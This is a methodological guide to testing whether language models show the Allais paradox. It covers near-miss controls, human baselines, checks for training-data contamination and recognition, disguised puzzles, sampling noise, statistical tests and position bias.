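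Choosing 1A and 2B is now consistent with expected utility theory. A model that picks 1A and then applies the lesson "choose alike in both" will pick 2A, which is plainly a mistake. Unlike the baseline, this control works best with both problems in one prompt, because a model that is given only one problem cannot match its answers. One can also ask afterwards whether choosing 1A and 2B violates expected utility theory, since a model may choose sensibly and still repeat the familiar claim that it does.

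Another control tests whether a model is repeating the usual human answer. It replaces the 1% chance of nothing in 1B with a further 1% chance of $1 million, so that 1B pays $5 million with probability 10% and $1 million otherwise. 1B then never pays less than the sure $1 million in 1A. A model that still chooses 1A because "people prefer certainty" has not accounted for the changed payoff.

Unlike the original problems, these controls can be answered wrongly. That makes them comparable to altered puzzles, where researchers have found that memorised solutions can lead to errors. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured how well nine models could complete 30 riddles word for word, then tested them on the genuine riddles and on altered ones. An increase of one standard deviation in memorisation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the genuine riddles and by 0.76 on the altered ones.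 For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. The eleven models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions, often giving remembered solutions that no longer fitted.

Each control should have its own session, because a model that sees several near misses in one session may learn to look for the alteration. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), models answered altered problems better when given either the original problem with its solution or other altered problems as examples, although they still did much worse than on the originals.

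Most of these results come from old models, and current ones may pass such controls easily. Passing is weak evidence that a model recognises the paradox and notices the change, because a model that only compares expected values will also take the 12% chance of $5 million. Failing is much more informative, because neither careful arithmetic nor any sensible preference explains it.

### How fragile the pattern is in people

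Whether a model's answers to a new item are human-like depends on how people answer that item, and they may not show the Allais pattern. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalysed 9,152 pairs of answers from 83 experiments in 30 studies (81 experiments in 29 studies in the published version) and concluded that the pattern is fragile.

A few of these experiments show how much the design matters. Conlisk tested students and varied the display and the stakes. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller varied the stakes for a representative sample of the Dutch population. Israel Finkelshtain and Eli Feinerman rewrote the problems as an everyday decision on a farm. All of them used Allais's probabilities, but the last row of the table comes from an experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues that used very different ones.

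| Design | People | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern | Allais shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, plain list, imaginary millions | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% | +36.8 |
| Students, three steps, imaginary millions | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% | −6.2 |
| Students, plain list, small real prizes | 49 | 4.1% | 6.1% | −2.0 |
| Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% | +18.4 |
| Dutch public, small imaginary prizes | 501 | 15.4% | 5.8% | +9.6 |
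| Dutch public, small real prizes | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% | +11.4 |
| Farm decision, imaginary prizes up to about $68,000 | 180 | 12.2% | 11.1% | +1.1 |
| p = 0.45, q = 0.20, small real prizes | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% | −53.0 |

Conlisk's three-step display turned a large Allais shift into a small reverse one without changing the prizes or probabilities. In the Dutch sample, cutting the top prize from over $5 million to $28 roughly halved the shift, while actually paying out the small prizes made little difference. The farm version produced almost no shift. The setting could be the cause, but the prizes were also far below Allais's millions, so the experiment does not show that a practical setting removes the pattern by itself.

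Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated each effect with the other design features held constant. Presenting the options as plain lists of probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies, made the Allais pattern 13.5 percentage points more common. Each increase of 0.1 in M/H, the ratio of the middle prize to the top prize, added about 2 points. Their estimates imply that a tenfold increase in imaginary prizes adds about 4 points, and a tenfold increase in real prizes about 11. The real prizes were mostly small, however, so the larger figure is weak evidence about very large prizes. The reverse pattern was more likely when the probability was split evenly between the top prize and nothing, with p − q about as large as q.

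The effect of real payment is less certain. Across all the experiments, people with imaginary prizes showed the Allais pattern about three times as often as the reverse, while those with real prizes showed the reverse slightly more often. But experimenters cannot pay out millions, so the real prizes were usually small, and the probabilities often differed too. With stakes and probabilities held constant, real payment lowered the rate of the Allais pattern by about 10 percentage points, but this estimate is not statistically significant after allowing for similarities between experiments by the same team.

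Every prize is imaginary for a language model, so the natural comparison is with people who also answer about imaginary prizes. Each variant needs its own human baseline, from people who read the same text with the same numbers and display. Rates from Allais's original problems are not a substitute. Suppose a model shows a shift of 37 points on the original and none on the tied variant. The model may have recognised the original and repeated the human answer, but people answering from their own preferences might produce much the same two results, because the tied variant hardly triggers the pattern in them either.

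Researchers need a human baseline to call a model human-like, less biased than people, or a mere imitator of them. They can check whether the model's choices satisfy expected utility theory without one, because the algebra gives the answer for any p and q.

### Checklist for an item

1. All four options use only the outcomes M, H and nothing, and each of these means the same in both problems.
2. The probabilities in each option add up to one, and the p and q from Problem 1 also give Problem 2.
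3. B's expected value differs from A's by the same amount in both problems. If the item is meant to be a tie, that amount is zero.
4. Choosing A twice and choosing B twice both make sense for some plausible utility function. If one option is better for everybody, the item is a near-miss control and needs a label that says so.
5. The text does not mention Allais or a paradox, and it avoids the 89%, 10% and 1% split, prizes of one and five million, and Savage's tickets.
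6. The item differs from the next one on the ladder in only one respect: wording, numbers, setting or display.
7. The prompt rules out outside reasons for choosing, such as blame, lost funding or a limit on how much the recipient can use.
8. There is a near-miss version with a clearly wrong answer.
9. A sample of people has answered exactly the same text, with imaginary prizes.
10. Nobody has published the item. Worked examples like the tied variant stop being new once they are online, so a serious test should draw fresh values of p and q and a fresh setting each time.

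## Checking whether a model recognises the problem

A model that has learned from many discussions of the Allais paradox may recognise its structure even in a new item, such as the tree-planting problem, that has no sentence in common with Allais's problems. Researchers have several ways to check for this, but all of them have weaknesses, and they do not all check the same thing.

There are three separate claims to consider: that the text was in the training data, that the model recognised the problem, and that recognition changed the answer. Only the third directly undermines a test result, and it doesn't follow from the other two. A model can also recognise a problem whose text wasn't in its training data, because a new variant still has Allais's structure.

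### Was the text in the training data?

Even without a statistical test, it can be assumed that a large model's training data includes Allais's original problems. It is less certain that the data includes variants from a journal article or a dataset. Researchers can use membership inference tests to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. Many of these tests rely on models usually assigning higher probability to text from their training data than to similar text from elsewhere.

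Tests that use only a model's output to detect whether a text was in its training data do not work well. Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared the leading methods of this kind and a new one of their own on several models. Every method scored about 0.5 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and always ranking a training text above an unseen one scores 1.

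Stronger tests require training many reference models, some on data that includes the text and some on data that doesn't, to compare how well they predict it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled one of the strongest tests up to models with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Someone studying a commercial model's answers to an Allais variant can't realistically run such a test.

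A simpler check is to give the model the beginning of a text and ask it to continue. *The Riddle Riddle* measured memorisation this way. With Allais's problems, the text has to be cut early, because a model given "a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million" can work out the missing 1% by subtraction. A more informative test is to give the model all of Problem 1 and ask what question usually comes next. A model that produces the 11% and 10% lotteries clearly knows the pair. Failing to produce them is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a model can know a text well without being able to recite it, as DeepSeek-R1 seemed to with exam questions.

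The only way to be sure that a model was not trained on a text is to write the text after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Once the text is published, though, newer models may have been trained on it. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested four models on scenarios they had written themselves. They finished collecting answers in January 2025, and the latest cutoff among the models was May 2024. When they repeated the experiment with newer models, the scenarios were already online, so they could no longer claim that the texts were new.

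Companies also change their models after release. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) planned to use the Linda problem in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* The problem describes an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second description, although it cannot be the more likely one. ChatGPT consistently made this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, in early trials. The day after Suri described this finding in a widely read social media post, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, so the researchers had to write a new problem. They suspect, but don't know, that training on human feedback caused the change.

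A test of Allais variants should use a fixed model version, record the date and keep its items private until testing is over. If the items were written after the model's training cutoff, that shows only that the model had not seen their exact text. It could still have recognised their structure.

### Did the model recognise it?

The obvious check is to ask the model, after it has answered, "Does this resemble a problem you know? If so, which one?" An open question is better than "Is this the Allais paradox?", because a model may say yes to that without having recognised the problem. The model should also be asked the open question about some ordinary pairs of gambles. If it names Allais for those too, naming Allais is not good evidence that it recognised the problem.

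Asking a model whether it recognises the problem prompts it to look for a match. It may choose between the tree-planting schemes without connecting them to Allais, then make the connection when asked. A yes therefore shows that the model can recognise the problem, not that it did so while choosing. A no isn't reliable either. Nunes and colleagues point out that models, like people, are poor at introspection, so their accounts of their own abilities are likely to mislead.

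Whether a model can name a problem may also have little to do with how it behaves. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had twelve fairly small open-weight models play well-known economic games and tested in separate sessions whether they could name each game. Their success at naming the games predicted none of the behavioural measures.

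A model's choices sometimes revealed more than whether it named the problem. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it, and rejection normally leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf also ran a version in which rejecting gave the responder 40 points, so any offer below 40 was worth refusing. Qwen3-32B refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37. People are said to switch from refusing to accepting at roughly this point in the ordinary game, which suggests that the model applied a memorised threshold to a game where it no longer made sense.

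Another check is to search the model's written reasoning for words like "Allais", "common consequence", "certainty effect" or "Savage". This detects recognition while the model is choosing, without prompting that recognition. "Independence" is also an ordinary word in probability, so somebody has to read the passages where it appears. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, stronger models sometimes explicitly recognised the source of a disguised puzzle.

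If a search of the model's reasoning finds "Allais", the model recognised the problem, but this doesn't show that recognition changed its answer. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because a model can use an association without writing it down, some companies show users only a summary of the reasoning, and at the lowest reasoning settings there may be no reasoning to search.

Researchers can also take measurements inside open-weight models. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The prompts changed the game's presentation step by step, ending with options labelled Circle and Square. In one 8-billion-parameter model, an internal measurement surged late under every prompt with the labels Cooperate and Defect, but not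 with Circle and Square, which suggests that the surge depended on the familiar words. But one of the models tested switched from defecting to always cooperating while its internal profile stayed the same, so such measurements can miss an important change in behaviour.

Newer models are probably more likely to recognise a problem. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that they recognised social experiments more often than older models did, and concludes that more capable models are less suitable for repeating such experiments. Experiments on people have a similar weakness. The paper cites a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne in which the expected effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

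### Did recognition change the answer?

This calls for an experiment that varies recognition and keeps the problem the same. The simplest way is to give a model the same disguised variant with and without a sentence at the top:

> The following question is a version of the Allais paradox.

As in the baseline, each of the two problems gets its own session, and the test includes both option orders. The outcome to compare is the Allais shift. The original problems should go through the same procedure. If the name changes the answers to the variant but not to the original, a plausible explanation is that the model had already recognised the original without it.

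Here is how some invented results, in percentage points, might be read:

| Original, no name | Variant, no name | Variant with name | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | The model links the pattern to the paradox but did not connect the variant with it |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | The new wording or numbers removed the pattern, and recognition had little to do with it |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | The model shows the pattern until the name reminds it of the theory |
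| 0 | 0 | 0 | Calculation, recall and a stable preference all remain possible |

Naming the Allais paradox in the prompt may trigger recognition, but it may also lead the model to treat the question as a request to demonstrate the paradox. Two further versions of the prompt help to separate these effects. One calls the question a version of the Ellsberg paradox, which doesn't apply because the problem states every probability. The other says only that the question comes from a questionnaire about decisions. If "Ellsberg" changes the answers as much as "Allais" does, the model is probably reacting to the mention of a famous paradox rather than using information about the Allais paradox.

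The closest existing experiment is Bose's, which also produced the framing result described earlier. Bose adapted Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the experiment was not named, but did so in 83% of cases when it was named. Naming the experiment but replacing the lines with strings of invented symbols reduced this to 39%. In some of the answers that followed the group, the model stated the correct line and then chose the group's answer. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, with or without the name.

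Llama 3.3 70B did conform when the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as cooperative and fond of harmony, following the group in 46% of cases with lines but only 4% with symbols. It seems to have learned about one particular experiment, while gpt-oss-120B seems to have learned something more general.

Naming made almost no difference in an anchoring task, where gpt-oss-120B had to estimate invented quantities after seeing an arbitrary number. Its estimates stayed very close to that number with or without the name, perhaps reasonably, since it had nothing else to go on. So a name won't necessarily change a model's answers, and an effect that appears without the name may still involve recall. Bose has not yet run the version with a wrong name, so the results don't show whether a model is recognising the problem or following an instruction.

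Naming Allais's problems should increase the shift if the name prompts a model to make the usual human choices, and reduce it if the name prompts the model to apply expected utility theory. However, the experiment cannot reveal the theory's influence on a model that already chooses 1B and 2B every time. The tied variant, where expected values do not settle the choice, therefore suits this experiment better than the original numbers alone.

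### What disguise does to other famous puzzles

No published study appears to have run the naming experiment on Allais's problems, but many have disguised other puzzles and measured the effect on the answers. In an early example, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems from psychology. It answered six correctly, and on the other six it made mistakes that people commonly make.

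When the problems were then slightly altered, GPT-3 gave answers that no attentive person would give. One problem states that 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. When asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. In another problem, the model must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. It chose the correct pair, but switched to a wrong one when the cards were listed in a different order.

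GPT-3 also preferred sure outcomes to gambles with slightly higher expected values in a set of problems modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's. This certainty effect is close to the one in Allais's problems, but Kahneman and Tversky's problems are famous too. Binz and Schulz concluded that they could not tell from the classic problems alone whether GPT-3 was reasoning or repeating text from its training data.

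Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. Each problem has an altered partner with the same logic, and the model answers both. Pairs that the model gets right twice or wrong twice drop out. What remains is the number of pairs where only the original was right, n₁₂, and the number where only the altered version was right, n₂₁. If the alteration makes no difference, these should be about equal. The test, known as McNemar's, calculates

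z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂).

Suppose that among 200 pairs, the model gets only the original right in 30 and only the altered version right in 10. Then z = −20/√40, or about −3.2. A value this far from zero would be very unlikely if the alteration did not matter.

In one experiment, models did better when the question was preceded by a solved example of the Linda problem than when the example was the same problem about somebody called Bob. They also did worse on a well-known puzzle about racing 25 horses when the horses were changed to bunnies. But in another experiment, Llama 3 70B still did well when "all" and "some" were replaced with synonyms, a change that caused errors in most of the other models. Adding hints, such as the name of the fallacy, improved the answers, which is another reason to expect that naming Allais's problems would affect how models answer them.

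The models in that study are more than two years old, but newer ones show the same weakness. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni tested 16 configurations of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Nearly all the answers to classic probability paradoxes were correct, apart from those on Simpson's paradox. On disguised versions, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average, and the models that did worst lacked explicit reasoning. The fall may understate how much the models relied on familiarity, because the stronger ones recognised some of the disguised problems. It may also overstate that reliance if the new stories were harder to follow. The researchers left one puzzle out of the comparison for that reason.

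Their altered Monty Hall problem shows how recognising a problem can mislead a model. In the classic version, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times in three. In the altered version, two doors hide sheep instead of goats, and the contestant wants one particular sheep rather than the car, because a billionaire will pay a great deal for it. The host can't tell the two sheep apart and reveals the ordinary one.

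If the contestant's first door hides the valuable sheep, which has probability 1/3, the host has to reveal the ordinary sheep. If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, which adds 1/6. If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host never reveals that sheep. The first door therefore hides the valuable sheep with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, and the contestant should stay. Several models gave the standard advice to switch, which is the kind of error that near-miss controls are meant to reveal.

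A single altered version can be very misleading, though. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. It was right in all 500 answers to the original conjunction problem and wrong in all 500 answers to an edited one. On 30 further versions it was wrong 54% of the time overall, but it got nine of them wrong every time and eleven right every time. The researchers say that the contrast between the original and altered versions does not prove memorisation.

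Counting only a model's choices can miss framing effects, as Jev's results show. Jev chose the sure option nearly every time, whether the prompt described outcomes as gains or as losses. But describing them as losses raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 points in the original problem and lowered it by 11 points in the edited one. An Allais test on a model that reports such probabilities should record them as well as the choices.

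Models can also be sensitive to wording when no famous puzzle is involved. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on simple inferences with words like "probably" and "might". Asking whether a conclusion was "not correct" instead of "incorrect" changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. A lower score on a reworded problem therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to recognise it. One check is to reword some obscure problems just as heavily and see whether the model's answers change as much.

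### Some behaviour does carry over to new problems

The rule-application experiment by Nunes and colleagues suggests the opposite. In its scenarios, the text of a rule conflicts with its purpose. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance by unruly pets. A blind customer's guide dog violates the text of the rule but not its purpose, and a badly behaved monkey does the reverse. The researchers wrote a matching set of new scenarios, then gave either the original set or the new one to each of 115 people and to each of many separate runs of each model.

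Both the text and the purpose influenced the models' judgments in the new scenarios, as they had in the published ones. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new scenarios, and so did all four models. Nobody had predicted or published this difference, so the models cannot have memorised it.

The disguise was mild, however. In the new restaurant scenario, a service dog replaces the guide dog and a squawking parrot replaces the monkey. This rules out recall of the exact text, but a model could still recognise the scenario. The masked probability puzzles changed the whole story, which may partly explain why they caused more trouble.

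Suri and colleagues also found human-like behaviour with new prompts. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to think of a random number and then estimate how many books a bartender in Memphis owns. The average estimate was 21 when the number was between 10 and 20, and 106 when it was between 100 and 200. People given almost the same prompt averaged about 23 and 81. The researchers also replaced the Linda problem with a description of a woman in a colourful coat reading in a café. ChatGPT judged "an artist who likes to read" more likely than "an artist" in 18 of 20 trials, as did 10 of 20 people.

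These answers can't have come from memory of the exact prompts, but they may still come from the training data. Suri and colleagues suggest that the patterns of ordinary language might be enough to produce such effects. A model could similarly learn to prefer certain outcomes from the way people write about risk, and then show the Allais pattern on a new item that it does not recognise. Finding the pattern in a well-disguised variant would be evidence against recall of Allais's problems, but it would not show where the tendency came from.

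### Why puzzles are an imperfect guide

Most of this evidence comes from problems with a correct answer. If a model solves the original but fails the disguised version, something has gone wrong, because the logic is the same. But in each of Allais's problems, taken alone, either choice is acceptable. A model can therefore take the sure million in the original and the riskier tree-planting scheme in the disguised version without making a mistake. Its preferences about trees and money may differ, or the new odds may make the risk more attractive.

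One can still use Jiang and colleagues' method if the disguise changes only the wording. One counts how often the model switches from the safer option to the riskier one, and how often it does the reverse, instead of counting right and wrong answers. It is better to use many different items than repeated answers to a single item, because repeated answers could be paired in many different ways. When the numbers or the setting change, there is no reason to expect the model to make the same choice. One then has to compare the two choices within each variant, since expected utility theory requires those to match.

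Tests on puzzles may also exaggerate how much a model depends on recognition. A model that can't recall the answer to Monty Hall has to work through conditional probabilities, which is easy to get wrong. Allais problems are easier to handle without recalling the lesson, because the model can choose consistently by multiplying each prize by its probability. A disguise that makes a model fail Monty Hall might therefore leave its answers to an Allais variant unchanged, even if it relied on memory for both originals.

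## Sampling and scoring the answers

A model answers each problem in a fresh session, so an item yields the share of safer choices on each problem but no paired answers. Researchers who study people usually have each person's answers to both problems, and they count how many of these pairs violate expected utility theory. Pairing a model's separate answers and counting violations the same way can produce a high rate even if the model treats the two problems identically.

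### The Allais shift

Suppose a model takes the safer option 70% of the time in both problems. Pairing its answers at random gives the Allais pattern in 0.70 × 0.30 = 21% of pairs and the reverse pattern in 0.30 × 0.70 = 21%. In total, 42% of pairs count as violations, which is within the range of 27% to 61% from the early experiments on people, even though the model behaves the same way in both problems. These violations reflect only how much its answers vary from run to run. A model that chose at random with equal odds would reach 50%.

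The Allais shift is a better measure. It is the safer option's share in Problem 1 minus its share in Problem 2, which here is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

For people who answer both problems, the shift also equals the Allais share minus the reverse share, however their answers are paired. The Allais share is everyone who took 1A except those who also took 2A, and the reverse share is everyone who took 2A except those who also took 1A. Both shares exclude the same people, so the subtraction cancels them out. A model's shift from separate sessions can therefore be compared with a shift from people who saw both problems.

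The shift loses some information. If 30% of people show the Allais pattern and 30% show the reverse, the shift is zero. Separate sessions could not reveal such a split anyway.

### Noise in common-consequence and common-ratio problems

A chooser with stable preferences may still answer differently on different occasions. In the simplest description, the chooser compares expected utilities with some random error. The larger the difference in expected utility, the more often the chooser picks the better option. If there is no difference, the chooser picks each option half the time.

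The difference in expected utility between the two options is the same in both halves of a common-consequence problem. In the original problems, it is 0.11 u(1) − 0.10 u(5) − 0.01 u(0). If the noise is equally strong in both halves, the two shares should therefore be equal and the expected shift is zero, whatever the utility function.

In common-ratio problems, by contrast, noise alone can produce what looks like a human bias. In the earlier example of a sure $3,000 against an 80% chance of $4,000, dividing both chances of winning by four also shrinks the difference in expected utility to a quarter, while the noise stays the same. With one standard form of noise (logistic), a chooser who takes the safer option 80% of the time in the first problem will take it only 59% of the time in the second. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid,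 2026) gives a more extreme example in which a chooser never takes the safer option in the first problem but takes it 21% of the time after the chances shrink.

This kind of noise is built into language models. A model that answers with a single token, the unit of text it produces, scores each possible token and then samples one, favouring high scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this sampling is equivalent to adding independent random errors to the scores and picking the highest. So if a model's scores were proportional to expected utility, sampling alone would produce a shift in common-ratio problems. A model that reasons before answering has another source of noise, because its reasoning differs between runs.

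Noise can also come from the utility function, for instance if a model is more cautious on some runs than on others. Each run then obeys the independence axiom, so the shares stay equal even in a common-ratio problem. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider this the better version of expected utility with noise, partly because independent errors can make a chooser take an option that is plainly worse. The near-miss control with a 12% chance of $5 million is a rough check, because a varying utility function can't explain why a model would occasionally take the 11% chance of $1 million instead.

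Common-consequence problems are safer, but noise can still distort their results because it may be weaker when one option is certain. A sure $1 million is easy to evaluate, whereas both options in Problem 2 are gambles. Suppose a model that prefers the safer option chooses it 73% of the time in Problem 1, and the noise is twice as strong in Problem 2. With logistic noise, the model chooses the safer option 62% of the time in Problem 2, an Allais shift of 11 points without any change in preference. For a model that prefers the riskier option, the same noise raises the safer option's share from 27% to 38%, a shift of −11 points. The noise could instead be stronger in Problem 1, since 1B has three outcomes to weigh.

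McGranaghan and colleagues dealt with this in their choice experiment by using pilot data to pick prizes for which noise would push the shift up in some problems and down in others. A test of models can do the same by using some values of the larger prize H above the point where the model is indifferent and some below it. A shift caused by noise changes direction when the preferred option changes, but a pull towards certainty raises the share of 1A on both sides of that point.

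### Weak and strong tests

Echenique and Tserenjigmid distinguish two tests that use pairs of choice problems. The weak test requires the safer option's share of choices to be the same in both problems. The strong test only requires both shares to be on the same side of 50%, because an option counts as preferred if the chooser takes it more than half the time. A drop from 80% to 59% therefore passes the strong test, but a drop from 80% to 35%, which Kahneman and Tversky found for the common-ratio problem above, fails.

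The strong test leads to the right conclusion about expected utility under most standard descriptions of noise, including those under which the weak test fails. It also works for common-consequence problems. But it misses real changes when both percentages are on the same side of 50%, such as a fall from 95% to 60%. For common-consequence problems, it therefore makes sense to report the Allais shift along with the strong test's result.

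The strong test works better on repeated answers from one model than on answers from a group. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both problems. They always choose it in the first problem, but noise makes them choose it only half the time in the second. The other third always choose the riskier option. The share choosing the safer option then falls from 67% to 33%, which fails the test, though nobody's preferences have changed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that with symmetric noise and stable preferences, one person's choice probabilities under two ways of asking need not be equal, but must fall on the same side of one half. They point out that experiments almost never collect enough answers from one person to check this. With a language model, 200 answers are easy to collect. Pooling answers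 across models or wordings creates the same problem as pooling across people, so each item needs its own test.

### Paired choices or paired valuations

The strong test responds to a proposal by McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024). In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, they argued that choices reveal little about common-ratio preferences without strong assumptions about noise. They instead asked 900 participants for valuations, the amounts that would make two options equally good. If the noise in these amounts averages zero, people without a common-ratio preference should give the same average valuation in both problems. They found no systematic common-ratio preference.

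Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that average monetary valuations are unreliable if the noise is in utility. Suppose the utility of an amount is its square root, and a gamble is worth 5 units of utility, or $25. If noise moves the 5 up or down by 1, the stated values are $36 and $16, which average $26. In a version with a quarter of the winning chances, the same noise moves the 5 up or down by 4, so the stated values are $81 and $1, which average $41. Checking which valuation is higher, instead of averaging them, avoids this distortion but can fail if the errors in the two valuations are related.

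Under the strong test, 41% of 143 earlier common-ratio experiments showed the usual effect and 7% showed the reverse. In the 2024 paper's experiments, 10% showed the usual effect and 10% the reverse. Part of the gap arises because earlier researchers mostly used probabilities and prizes that were likely to produce the effect. So the dispute is partly about whether a bias has to appear across arbitrary problems to count, and researchers testing language models have to settle this before choosing their items.

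Asking for valuations instead of choices may also change the result. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which the same people gave both. People tended to look more cautious in their valuations than in their choices when a sure amount was set against a three-outcome lottery, as in Problem 1. The two methods did not differ systematically when both options were simple lotteries, as in Problem 2. Valuations might therefore give a larger Allais shift than choices do, so a model's choices should be compared with human choices.

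Varying the top prize H, as with the tied variant, combines the two approaches. When answers are noisy, the switching point is the H at which the safer option's share of answers crosses one half. If the switching point is $66 in Problem 1 and $61 in Problem 2, the top prize has to be $5 higher for the model to give up the safer option when that option is certain.

### Comparing the original with a variant

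Suppose a model answers each problem of the original and of a disguised variant 200 times. These invented results show the share choosing the safer option:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Allais shift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| Variant | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.049 |
| Variant minus original | | | 0.22 | 0.051 |

The standard error shows how much a result would typically vary if one collected the answers again. For a share s from n answers, the squared standard error is s(1 − s)/n. The squared errors of all four shares add up, so the standard error of the difference between the shifts is

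√[(0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.61 × 0.39 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 200] ≈ 0.051.

The difference of 0.22 is more than four times its standard error, with a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.32, so chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain it. The original passes the strong test, but the variant also fails this one because 0.61 and 0.38 are on opposite sides of one half, each more than three standard errors away from it.

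Whatever pulls the model towards certainty in the variant may also be present in the original, where the shares choosing the safer option are so close to zero that the same pull would hardly change them. In the variant, the odds of taking the safer option are 0.61/0.39 = 1.56 in Problem 1 and 0.38/0.62 = 0.61 in Problem 2, about 2.6 times higher in the first. Multiplying the original's odds in Problem 2 by the same 2.6 would raise its share from 2% to only 5%. With 200 answers per problem, we can't reliably distinguish that 3-point shift from the observed shift of 1 point.

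The difference in log-odds between the two problems is 0.94 for the variant and 0.42 for the original. The gap of 0.52 has a standard error of 0.69, so the underlying effect may be the same in both versions even though the model's behaviour clearly differs between them.

Likewise, a model that almost always takes the safer option has little room to take it more often. Buchanan and Foster show that the information an answer gives about the strength of a preference is proportional to s(1 − s), which is largest when s is one half. An answer at s = 3% gives about an eighth as much information as one at 50%. They recommend a broad first round of questions, then a second round concentrated where the model is nearly indifferent. For Allais problems, this again means adjusting H. With open-weight models, researchers can also read the internal scores for the two options, which reveal a weak tendency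 even if sampling would almost never produce the less likely answer.

### Two hundred answers to one item

The standard error in the example measures only variation between runs with the same text. Collecting 2,000 answers instead of 200 would shrink it to about 0.016, but would not show how the model answers a different variant. At a temperature of zero, which removes randomness from sampling, all 200 answers might be identical.

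Wording can greatly affect a model's answers. Buchanan and Foster asked seven open-weight models to choose between investment portfolios, presenting the same choices in three wordings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated risk aversion was about 60 times higher in the standard wording than in a compact table. The answers also depend on which items are selected. Qwen3-8B leaned towards the first option in one set of portfolio pairs but towards the second in randomly drawn sets.

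Suppose a model's true Allais shift varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. In the earlier experiments on people that McGranaghan and colleagues compiled, the standard deviation was 17 points among experiments that used Allais's own probabilities and 23 among the rest, though some of that variation comes from small samples and differences in design.

If a researcher collects all 200 answers per problem on one item, the standard error of the model's average shift across items is about 21 points, and collecting more answers on that item can't lower it below 20. Spreading the 200 answers evenly over 20 items lowers it to about 7 points.

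The items need to differ in more than wording. Ten paraphrases of the tree-planting problem with the same numbers are closer to one item than to ten. Researchers should fix the rule for generating items before seeing any answers, and vary the probabilities, prizes and settings. They can then compute one shift per item and base the standard error on the spread of those shifts.

Because there is only one set of original problems, a fair comparison sets its shift against the whole range of shifts among the variants. If 20 variants have an average shift of 15 points and a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of 1 point on the original is not unusual. The same 1-point shift would be unusual if nearly all the variants shifted by between 10 and 20 points.

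### Position bias

Some models favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. A model that always picks the first option can look consistent, but it will show the Allais pattern every time if the safer option comes first in Problem 1 and second in Problem 2.

Buchanan and Foster measured how often position decided the choice by presenting each pair of portfolios in both orders. A model that responds to the content should pick the same portfolio both times and therefore switch positions. They counted how often each of the seven open-weight models stayed in the same position instead:

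| Type of choice | Decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| Higher return comes with higher risk | 14% |
| Both portfolios have equal estimated utility | 42% |

Each row covers 1,260 comparisons. Position bias is hard to detect with easy questions and strongest when the options are nearly tied, so it most affects items like the tied variant. When the two portfolios were identical, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B picked the same label almost every time. Asking for written reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Of four small models that explained their choice first, three became more biased and the fourth switched to favouring the other position. The study included no reasoning models, so newer models may do better.

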